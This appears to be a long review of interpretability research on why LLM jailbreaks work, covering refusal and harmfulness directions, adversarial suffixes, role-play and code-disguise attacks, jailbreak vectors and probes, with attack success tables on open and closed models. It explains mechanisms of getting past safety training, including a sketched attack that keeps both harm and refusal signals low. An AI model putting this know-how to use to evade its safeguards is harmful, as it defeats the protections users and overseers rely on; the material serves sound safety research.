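An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to people, that an attacker finds by automated search and appends to a request. Arditi and colleagues tested one on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their models. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length. Each time, they measured how closely the residual stream at the last token aligned with the refusal direction.

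The alignment was strong for the plain requests and stayed strong with the random strings, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the refusal direction usually attend to the request. When the suffix was added, much of their attention moved to it, and they contributed far less to the refusal direction.

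Random strings of the same length left the direction nearly intact, so this particular suffix caused the drop. The removal experiments show that losing the direction can stop refusals. To test whether the suffix stops refusals this way, researchers would have to restore the direction with the suffix still in the prompt and see whether the refusal comes back. The researchers also measured the change in attention but did not test its effect by redirecting the heads to the request.

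Arditi and colleagues presented this as a preliminary look at a single suffix on a single model, and other researchers have since studied many suffixes. The explanation describes what a known, successful suffix does to this network, but it doesn't help anyone predict which strings will have the same effect.

### Registering harm is separate from refusing

The "refusal direction" is named for what it does when researchers add or remove it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that it might actually represent harm or danger. Their method could not rule this out, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Their paper also cites earlier work in which adversarial suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. If harmfulness and refusal were the same direction, that result would be hard to reconcile with the sharp drop Arditi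 and colleagues saw along the refusal direction.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They compared the activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template has closed the user's message. Zhao and colleagues explained this choice in a post on the forum LessWrong. When they deleted the template tokens after the request, models refused harmful requests much less often, so refusal seemed to form at those tokens.

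Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer, so harmful requests that it answered looked like harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that it refused looked like other harmless requests at the first position and like refused harmful requests at the second.

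They then computed a harmfulness direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, measured at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

These groupings are correlations. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so the obvious causal test could not separate the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two directions should lead to different answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a harmful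 request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". Adding the refusal direction also changed it to "No".

A reader of the LessWrong post objected that answering "No" to a question is not refusing, so the test might show that the refusal direction fails to cause a real refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the name is mainly functional and that the direction seems to promote words that mean refusal, which vary with the context. They said that without the forced choice, a model steered this way sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No". The objection doesn't undermine the separation between the two directions, but it suggests that the refusal direction represents the wording of a refusal more than a decision to withhold help. We might expect this if refusal is a kind of text that training has made probable.

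When Zhao and colleagues measured jailbreak prompts in the same way, the refusal signal was generally low, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. However, the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, so a single average direction may measure some kinds of harm poorly.

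This separation suggests a way to distinguish Wei and colleagues' two explanations. The model should register the harm but fail to refuse if the cause is competing objectives, and should not register the harm if the cause is mismatched generalization.

### How role-play weakens the signal

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked for where role-play breaks the link between harm and refusal. They tested four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then placed both in four invented professional settings. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests when these were asked plainly, depending on the model and test set, but at most 10.4% under role-play. For every model except Gemma, the plain prompts included a short system message that the role-play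 prompts lacked, so role-play may not account for the whole drop.

The researchers measured how much of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests survives. Let d be the average harmful vector minus the average harmless one for plain requests, and let w be the same difference under role-play. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, they computed

(w·d) / (d·d).

A value of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means nothing is left along it. They called this ratio harmfulness retention when measured over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when measured over the template tokens that open the reply. The ratio can fall because the contrast shrinks or because it changes direction. For example, if d is (10, 0) and w is (2, 5), the ratio is 0.2, although w is more than half as long as d.

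On one of the two test sets, when role-play turned a refusal into some other reply, harmfulness retention in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 and refusal transfer was 0.09 to 0.14. The contrast between harmful and harmless requests had both shrunk and changed direction. In Gemma, it kept about 95% of its length at the request but only 25% at the start of the reply. So the models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently while processing them, but most of that difference was gone when they began to reply.

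When the model kept refusing under role-play, refusal transfer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30, but still far below 1, so most of the weakening occurs whether or not the jailbreak works. The comparison also rests on few cases in some settings. Llama 3.1-8B, for example, stopped refusing 453 requests in one setting and kept refusing only four. The order of the prompt may also explain part of the gap between the two ratios. A model processes text from left to right, so instructions placed after the request can affect the start of the reply but not how the model processes the request.

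Chowdhury and colleagues then tested for a causal effect, which the suffix experiment had not done. They left the role-play in the prompt and added the missing contrast, d − w, to the template tokens at one layer. With the best settings, the model refused every request. When they instead removed the plain contrast from ordinary harmful prompts, 96.8% of the replies were no longer refusals with the best settings. Both effects are causal, but their sizes are probably overestimated because the researchers measured them on the same requests they used to compute the directions, and searched over many layers and strengths.

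To test more carefully which parts of the role-play matter, they split each setting into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions about the task and format, and tried all eight combinations. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the share of harmful answers by 38.4 percentage points on average, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. The scenario and the closing instructions each had more effect when the other was present, so testing each part of a new role-play alone and adding up the results would not predict the role-play's strength.

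Using one set of requests, they computed the average change that each part makes to the template tokens. They then reversed that change on other requests, with the full prompt still in place but no persona. These are the changes in harmful answers, in percentage points:

| Model | Reversing the closing instructions' effect | Reversing the scenario's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | −29.4 | −54.5 |
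| Gemma 2-9B | −33.1 | −71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −10.9 | −36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | −35.0 | −13.2 |

This is strong evidence that role-play works partly by changing these few tokens. But reversing the scenario's effect also raised refusals of the matched harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit seems to make the model refuse more in general, without restoring its ability to refuse only harmful requests. The results were also less consistent when the prompt included a persona. In Llama, reversing the effect of the closing instructions cut harmful answers by 29.4 points without a persona, but raised them by 1.6 points with one.

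Chowdhury and colleagues used activation patching to trace the effects to particular components of Llama 3.1-8B. They copied the outputs of three attention heads in a middle layer from a run without the scenario into a run with it. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), while patching random groups of heads had no comparable effect. Copying the outputs from the run with the scenario into the run without it raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points. The scenario's effect therefore depends heavily on these heads but also involves other parts of the network.

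The function of these heads remains unclear. The researchers suspected that they distinguish carrying out an activity from analyzing it, but the results also changed when the researchers swapped the heads' outputs between two instructions that both asked for analysis in different words. They also did not find a chain of components leading from role-play to the lost refusal. The final test was not fully independent, because 230 of its 258 requests had appeared in earlier stages of the analysis.

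### Other attacks show other patterns

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. DAN gives the model an unrestricted persona. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers. CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. For successful prompts, the study measured the model's activations along the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt.

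In Llama, DAN prompts had a high harmfulness signal and a low refusal signal, which fits the competing objectives explanation. CodeAttack prompts were low on both signals and close to harmless requests, which fits mismatched generalization. PAIR prompts fit neither explanation, because their harmfulness signal was lower than that of ordinary harmless requests and their refusal signal was active, yet the model answered them. An active refusal signal at the end of the prompt may not be enough to make a model refuse, or the signal may measure something other than refusal in these rewritten requests.

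The three patterns are less distinct in Qwen, where DAN and PAIR prompts scored moderately to highly on both directions, and only CodeAttack looked much as it did in Llama. The measurements also depend on the layer. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and separate only in the late layers, so they would be hard to tell apart from layer 12 alone. Chua and colleagues found broadly similar directions in three more model families, with up to 14 billion parameters, although the two prompt directions were less separate in some of them.

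All these patterns are correlations, because Chua and colleagues did not change the signals in a jailbroken prompt one at a time to see which made the attack succeed. They did train models to link the two signals, and this defense helped least against CodeAttack, as we would expect if that attack leaves little harmfulness signal.

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered more attacks, testing seven on five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones using the activations at the last token. In Llama 2-7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from around the tenth layer. The probes classified some successful attacks, such as one built on nested fiction, as safe at every layer. They classified PAIR prompts as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones. The early-layer results are less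 reliable because the probes were not yet accurate there.

This may be consistent with the results of Chua and colleagues, who found almost no harmfulness signal in PAIR prompts, because He and colleagues probed the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal rather than harmfulness. If He and colleagues' probe measured refusal, both studies show that PAIR can succeed while the refusal signal is active. This remains a guess, partly because the studies used different models. He and colleagues also caution that their probe results are not causal evidence.

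He and colleagues also looked for the components that produce the words of a refusal. They used each attention head's output to calculate how much the head directly raises the score of a refusal word such as "Sorry", then subtracted how much it raises the score of an agreeing word such as "Sure". In Llama 2-7B, one head in layer 21 stood out for refusal and one in layer 26 for agreement. They scaled the refusal head's activity to equal 1 on plain harmful requests, and the agreement head's to equal 1 on harmless ones.

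The nested-fiction attack lowered the refusal head to 0.10 and raised the agreement head to 1.00. An adversarial suffix raised the agreement head from −0.02 to 0.98 but left the refusal head at 1.00, and PAIR gave almost the same result. He et al. conclude that all seven attacks suppress the refusal components, but the suffix and PAIR are exceptions in their own data.

The suffix result also fits poorly with the experiment on Qwen 1.8B, where an adversarial suffix suppressed both the refusal direction and the heads that feed it. The studies used different suffixes and models, and one head can stay active while the direction as a whole weakens. But from the Qwen result alone, a reader would probably have expected the refusal head in Llama 2 to become less active.

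He et al. tested how closely the two kinds of measurement agree. Across the five models, the correlation between the probe's safety score for a jailbreak and how far the jailbreak shifted the two groups of components was between 0.64 and 0.79. One measurement therefore accounts for about 41% to 62% of the variation in the other. Part of this agreement may come from the method, since the researchers chose the components using words derived from the probes' directions. They did not switch off the heads or restore their activity, so the study does not establish that either shift causes jailbreaks.

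### What changes while the model writes its answer

Most of these measurements stop at the last token before the reply. But a model can refuse and then answer, or start to answer and then stop at the end of a sentence, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did.

He and colleagues followed individual replies from Llama 2-7B token by token. With a plain harmful request, the refusal head was very active over the first few tokens, while the model was writing its apology. With a nested-fiction jailbreak, its activity stayed low, and the whole reply looked like an answer to a harmless request. With a jailbreak from AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable prompts by trial and selection, the head was active at first and the model began to refuse, but then the head's activity faded and the model answered.

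In all five models, jailbreaks that the model first refused and then answered scored as less safe on the probe than those it answered at once, even when both kinds had shifted the signal heads by the same amount. A reading taken just before the reply would correctly indicate that the model was about to refuse, but not that it would go on to answer. The token-by-token traces are single examples and involve no intervention, so they can't show why the model stopped refusing.

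Chua and colleagues found the opposite change. They averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of a reply and computed two new directions. The harmfulness direction is the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and the refusal direction is the difference between refusals and harmful answers. During successful DAN and PAIR attacks, both signals were strong once the model was writing, even if one had been weak at the end of the prompt. With CodeAttack, the signals were weaker, but the replies still looked different from harmless ones.

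Chua and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects the harm too late to stop answering. But by this stage the harmful answer is part of the text the model is reading, so the signal may reflect those words rather than a new judgment about the request. In their main comparison, they also measured each group of replies at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong signal easier to find. Lateness alone can't explain why the model continues, because Claude 3.5 Haiku also registered the harm late and did stop. To test the explanation, researchers could produce the same signal a few tokens earlier and see whether the model refuses.

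Chua and colleagues also describe an attack that would be harder to stop. It would keep the harmfulness signal low while the model reads the prompt and the refusal signal low while it writes, so that the model treats both the request and its own answer as harmless. No other study here comes as close to predicting a new family of attacks. But Chua and colleagues describe only the state of the network, and give no input that would produce it and no success rate. CodeAttack already nearly produces that state in Llama 3.1-8B. It leaves little harmfulness signal in the prompt and pushes the refusal signal below zero in the late layers during the reply.

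## Do different jailbreaks share one internal mechanism?

Role-play, disguised code and rewritten requests produce different activations in a jailbroken model, but these attacks might still share a step. If all jailbreaks stop refusals through one step, researchers who understand it know something about attacks that nobody has invented yet, and a defense that protects that step should work against those attacks too. Otherwise, each family of jailbreaks works in its own way, and researchers can learn little about one by studying another. Researchers have tested this by checking whether findings from some jailbreaks apply to others, and their results seem to conflict.

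### Undoing one jailbreak with the effect of another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how each type of jailbreak changes a model's activations. They had posted the first version of *Understanding Jailbreak Success* in June 2024, the month in which Arditi and colleagues published their paper on the refusal direction. They ran a model on the same harmful requests with and without a jailbreak and averaged the difference to get a jailbreak vector,

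v = mean of (h with the jailbreak − h without it),

where h is the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. They then subtracted v at every token while the model processed other jailbreaks. If two jailbreaks change the model in unrelated ways, subtracting one's vector should do little against the other.

The data covered 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. Most types came from Wei and colleagues, including role-play personas, eager openings and bans on refusal phrases. Ball and colleagues added others, such as adversarial suffixes. They studied four models that are easy to jailbreak and three more resistant Llama models. For each type that worked well on a model, they tested the vectors on up to 20 successful examples, so the success rate before subtraction was 100%. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. The table gives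 the average success rate that remained in five of the models. The last column shows the result when they first removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors.

| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 66.2% | 48.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 56.5% | 39.7% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 61.3% | 29.6% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 71.4% | 6.6% |
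| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 80.3% | 58.3% |

The averages include each vector's effect on its own type, but in the first four models that is only about one type in thirteen. On three models, even the vector from adversarial suffixes undid every readable jailbreak in the test. The weakest result on the four easier models was on Vicuna 7B, where a vector based on burying the request among unrelated tasks left 13.9% of jailbreaks working. There is less evidence from the Llama models because few jailbreaks worked on them, and the test on Llama 2 used only 37 examples.

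The vectors also point in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66 in the four easier models. Ball and colleagues could make models answer harmful requests by adding the vectors instead of subtracting them, and this worked much more often than adding a random vector.

A vector from one type of jailbreak stopped types that had played no part in making it, so this result is prediction across families, at least for a countermeasure. But Ball and colleagues left out attacks that encode the request in Base64 or ROT13, the clearest examples of mismatched generalization. These attacks are the most likely to work differently, since a model may not detect the harm in an encoded request at all.

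Subtracting the vectors also lowered accuracy on a standard knowledge test, by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 in the Llama models and 16 in Qwen, where this stopped nearly every jailbreak. Damage to the models alone can't explain why the jailbreaks failed, since random vectors of the same length stopped far fewer. But a strong enough push towards refusal might stop any jailbreak, however it worked. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the effect of a role-play scenario, their models also refused many more harmless requests.

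Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks share a drop in the harmfulness signal. Removing the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors made them much less effective in every model except MPT 7B, where it had little effect. But in all seven models, what remained of the vectors still worked better than random vectors, so the jailbreaks share something else too. The size of the drop also didn't track how often a jailbreak succeeded. One role-play prompt lowered the signal relatively little in Qwen but worked on about 96% of requests.

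Their harmfulness direction may be partly a refusal direction. They validated it by adding it to harmless requests and checking that the model refused, but Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal directions both pass this test.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports similar transfer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts images as well as text. When the researchers built their defense from two other datasets of attacks, attack success rates stayed within 1.7 points of those for the original dataset. A direction computed from one category of harm also worked on four others. These tests varied the source and subject of the requests more than the principle of the attack, so they provide less evidence about new families of attacks.

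### Predicting success for methods left out of training

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether a model's activations before it replies can predict if a jailbreak attempt will succeed. They collected 10,800 attempts covering 35 methods and 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models. They trained probes to separate successful attempts from failed ones, using the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. They used a linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold, as well as a small neural network and a small transformer, which can detect more complicated patterns.

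When the training and test data covered the same methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate on two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate on Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time, training on the rest and testing on the missing one. For each model, the table gives the average accuracy on the left-out methods and the success rate of the strongest method.

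| Model | Linear probe | Neural network | Transformer | Strongest method's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 52% | 61% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62% | 55% | 56% | 40% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 64% | 55% | 62% | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | 79% | 74% | 76% | over 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 51% | 48% | over 60% |

Kirch and colleagues compared these results with random guessing, which is right half the time. Many of the averages are near that level, and some are below it. They concluded that different methods exploit different features of a prompt, though they acknowledged that there might be a universal feature their probes can't detect.

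The low accuracies could also come from a mismatch between the training and test data. The training data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, but each left-out test set seems to have contained all 300 attempts by a method. On Llama 3.2-3B, no method succeeded more than about 14% of the time, so always predicting failure would have been right at least about 86% of the time. The probes did much worse than that, perhaps because training on balanced data made them predict success too often. A probe with a badly placed threshold can still give successful attempts higher scores than failed ones, and a measure of ranking would show whether these probes did.

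The scarcity of successful jailbreaks may also explain why Ministral is the exception. Kirch and colleagues note that Ministral had no explicit safety tuning, but it also provided the most successes for training the probes. The median jailbreak method worked on 26% of requests to Ministral, compared with 2% to 10% on the other models.

The researchers also used the probes to alter activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests. Pushing the activations towards what the neural network probe associated with jailbreak success raised the average share of harmful answers from 21.0% to 41.0%, and pushing them the other way cut it to 4.8%. So the features picked out by the probes affect the models' behavior. Since these requests contained no jailbreak, the features can't be entirely specific to particular jailbreak methods.

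### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

If jailbreaks work in different ways, researchers may need a separate explanation for each one. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) introduces LOCA, a method for explaining individual jailbreaks. LOCA finds a small set of changes to a model's activations that makes the model refuse a jailbreak it would otherwise answer.

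LOCA relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. The method then proceeds in steps:

1. Take a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. Pair each token of the jailbreak with a token of the plain request, repeating or skipping tokens where the lengths differ.
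2. Compute the probabilities that the model gives to the first token of its reply in each case. Measure the gap between them with the KL divergence, which is zero when they match.
3. For each token of the jailbreak and each feature direction v, estimate how the gap would change if the activation's component along v took its value from the plain request. The estimate is (g·v) × ((h₀ − h)·v), where h is the jailbreak's activation at that token, h₀ is the paired activation from the plain request, and g is the gradient of the gap with respect to h.
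4. Make the one change that should shrink the gap most, and leave the rest of the activation alone.
5. Recompute everything with that change in place, and repeat up to 20 times.

Suppose the component along some feature is 1 in the jailbreak and 4 in the plain request, and raising it by 1 would shrink the gap by about 0.5. The estimated change in the gap is then −0.5 × 3 = −1.5. If no other change is estimated to shrink the gap more, LOCA sets the component to 4.

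Kumar and Ahuja tested the method on successful jailbreaks from the dataset of Kirch and colleagues. In the early layers of Llama 3.1-8B, it restored refusal after six to eight changes on average. It needed about nine to twelve in Qwen3-8B and two Gemma models, and in some of these models it worked reliably only in later layers. Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, usually failed even after 20 changes. They average their estimates over all tokens and choose every change at once, so they can't account for how one change alters the effect of the next.

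The comparison uses a narrow definition of refusal, counting a reply as a refusal if its first token matches that of the model's original refusal. But in 10.0% of the eligible pairs for Llama, the harmful answer and the refusal already began with the same word. For instance, a refusal and an answer formatted as a Roman-numeral list can both begin with "I". In such cases LOCA has almost no gap to close, and the measure can record a refusal when the model didn't refuse. Kumar and Ahuja also had a judge model evaluate whole replies for 50 Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA still did better than the other methods.

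The feature labels are uncertain too. For one jailbreak that gives the model a privileged "developer" mode, two changes in a middle layer restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that is active after harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature associated with requests for code. The jailbreak may have made a harmful request look like ordinary programming, which would explain why these changes worked. In an early layer, the method needed five changes, to features with labels such as newsletters and website cookies. The last change strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, yet the model refused. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

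LOCA worked about as well when the researchers paired the tokens of the two requests at random. They suggest that most tokens of a plain harmful request carry a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA's changes may restore refusal by adding a general signal of harm, without reversing what this jailbreak did at those particular tokens.

LOCA also can explain a jailbreak only after it has succeeded. Kumar and Ahuja interpreted one jailbreak in detail, which isn't enough to establish that different families work through different features. To test that, researchers could apply LOCA to many jailbreaks and check whether the same features recur within a family but not between families.

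### More than one refusal direction

The loss of the refusal direction is the obvious candidate for a shared mechanism, but a model may have several such directions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for directions that cause refusals when added and stop them when removed.

They found whole regions of such directions, which they call cones. A cone with perpendicular basis directions b₁ to bₙ contains every combination

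λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, although more of the directions worked poorly in the larger cones.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one refusal direction, a second, perpendicular one became weaker in later layers. They then required that removing either direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions, each generally less effective than the one before. In Gemma 2-2B, removing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the standard refusal direction. This suggests that the directions affect partly separate mechanisms.

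A direction found this way might be one that no prompt affects. To check, the researchers optimized adversarial suffixes partly to suppress one of the independent directions. The suffixes weakened it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Text can therefore act on more than one refusal mechanism, but the result doesn't show that jailbreaks do so when they aren't optimized to suppress such a direction. The search for directions also used the same target replies for each one, which may have kept it from finding mechanisms that differ more.

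Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models. Some kinds concerned safety, while others were responses to requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions for different kinds typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar result for two directions about 75 degrees apart in Gemma 2-9B. Adding a direction changed the vocabulary of a refusal but not the decision to refuse.

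When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals almost disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. So adding any of several directions can produce refusals, but removing one is not equivalent to removing another.

Subtracting one of Ball and colleagues' jailbreak vectors mostly amounts to adding something that promotes refusal. If many directions can promote refusal, one jailbreak's vector could stop another jailbreak even if the two had suppressed different things.

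### Different causes and a common late step

Jailbreaks could start to affect a model in different ways and still weaken refusal in a similar way just before the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues found something like this within a single type of attack. In Llama 3.1-8B, the scenario in a role-play prompt worked mainly through three attention heads in layer 15, while the closing instructions about task and format worked mainly through other components. Replacing the output of the part of layer 10 that processes each token separately cut harmful answers by 33.3 points, and replacing three heads in layer 12 cut them by 29.5. All of these components affected refusal at the few template tokens that open the reply.

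Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, found evidence that models represent harm first and that refusal follows from it. In Gemma 2-2B and Llama 3.1-8B, they looked for features that affect refusal in seven categories of harm. They treated the features common to all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. When they suppressed the harm features, the refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a much larger random set of features lowered the refusal features by only 5% and 19%.

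Yeo and colleagues then compared harmful requests reworded to look harmless with versions of the same requests that stated the harm openly. The table shows how much weaker the features were in the disguised versions.

| Model and outcome | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, jailbreak succeeded | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, jailbreak failed | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, jailbreak succeeded | 40% | 10% |
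| Llama, jailbreak failed | 10% | 5% |

In both models, the refusal features dropped much more when the jailbreak worked than when it failed. The harm features dropped sharply in Gemma but hardly at all in Llama, so the same type of attack can have a similar late effect with or without a large loss of the harm signal. The drop in refusal features is partly expected, because the researchers chose these features for their effect on refusal and, for the successful jailbreaks, kept only pairs in which the model refused the open version and answered the disguised one.

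A shared late step would explain why Ball and colleagues and Kirch and colleagues got such different results. In an invented example, a model refuses whenever its refusal score is above 5, and a plain harmful request scores 10. Role-play lowers the score by 7 and a rule about style lowers it by 6, through different components. Adding back either 6 or 7 points stops both jailbreaks, so the two vectors are interchangeable. But someone who knows all this still can't predict how much a new kind of prompt will lower the score. A probe trained on role-play and style rules might not help either, because it could learn features specific to those methods instead of the score. The two sets of results could therefore both be true of the same model.

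The late step is probably not the same in every jailbreak. Chua and colleagues and He and colleagues found that PAIR's rewritten requests can succeed while signs of refusal stay active. An expert who tested the visualization tool *NeuroBreak* (2025) likewise concluded that some attack families make the model fail through a shared pathway, while rewritten instructions do so through a different one. Rewriting may change what a prompt asks for, so the model could be answering a milder request with its ability to refuse intact.

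*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) also reports that the suppression of safety features did not correlate significantly with attack success. Of the four measures tested, only changes in the pathways from input to output did, with a correlation of 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Plots in *TERM* (2026), based on Llama 3.1-8B's activations over the first few tokens of its replies, also hint at variety. Jailbreak families appear in several regions, and some overlap with harmless requests. But the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can hide a direction that the families share.

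A detector that reads the late step could still work on many attacks it was not built for. Yeo and colleagues trained probes only on plain requests, then tested them on disguised harmful requests that had jailbroken the model. They counted a probe as correct if it labeled a successful jailbreak harmless, because the model had treated it as harmless. A probe limited to the refusal features correctly labeled 85% of the jailbreaks in Gemma and 66% in Llama, compared with 52% and 3% for a probe that used all the activations.

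The 3% means that Llama's ordinary probe labeled 97% of the successful jailbreaks harmful, which is what a safety filter should do, provided that it doesn't also flag harmless requests written in the same style. The ordinary probe in Llama seems to detect mostly harm, while the probe on refusal features seems to detect whether the model is about to refuse. Researchers could repeat the left-out test of Kirch and colleagues with a probe limited to refusal features. If that probe predicted success for jailbreak methods missing from its training, this would be much better evidence that jailbreaks share a late step than the success of jailbreak vectors is.

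Even then, the detector would work only on prompts that someone had already thought of. It could warn that a new prompt is about to get past a model's refusal before the model responds, but anyone who has the prompt and the model can find out whether it works by running it. To forecast a new family of attacks, researchers would need to know which inputs set off the late step, and jailbreaks differ most in their inputs.

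## Were adversarial suffixes foreseen, and what explains them?

Researchers predicted adversarial suffixes about a month before anyone showed that they worked well. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues conjectured in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a better automated search over text could make safety-trained models produce harmful output. In July, Zou, Wang and colleagues demonstrated such a search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Most of the research on how the suffixes work appeared about two years later.

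### The conjecture of June 2023

Carlini and colleagues built on a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs optimized to make a neural network fail. In the best-known cases, researchers make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Carlini and colleagues asked whether safety training protects chat models against adversarial examples.

They first tried two existing methods of searching for text that would make a model produce a short piece of toxic text. Each method could change up to 30 tokens. The better one succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model with some safety training.

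The searches may have failed on Vicuna because it was robust, or because they were too weak to find strings that would have worked. To tell which, the researchers built test cases with known solutions. They ran GPT-2 on huge numbers of short strings until they found some that made it produce a particular unlikely token, then tested whether the search methods could find any string with the same effect. The better method solved 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust.

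Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that read images as well as text. Images are easier to optimize than text because a search can follow the gradient by changing each pixel slightly, whereas it can only swap one token for another, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of a swap. The image attack succeeded every time on all the open models they tried.

Their conjecture was based on these two results. An image enters the language model as a series of vectors, much as tokens do, so the image attacks proved that some vectors make these models produce harmful output. This did not prove that any text could do the same, since an image can produce vectors that match no token. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens, and the existing searches had missed solutions that were known to exist.

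### The suffixes of July 2023

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix that would make a model likely to open its reply by agreeing to the request. They expected a model that had begun this way to go on to answer. They credited this idea to Carlini and colleagues and to Wei and colleagues, who described prefix injection, in which the attacker simply asks for such an opening. The search replaced one token at a time and used gradients to narrow the candidates. To find suffixes that worked widely, they optimized each one for 25 requests at once, and some for several open models as well.

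With access to the weights, a single suffix worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna 7B and 84% of those to Llama 2-7B. Zou and colleagues then took suffixes they had made on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open chat model, and tried them on closed models with 388 new requests. These are the success rates:

| Model | Plain request | Asking for an agreeing opening | Best short suffix | Any of several suffixes |
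|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 5.7% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 13.1% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

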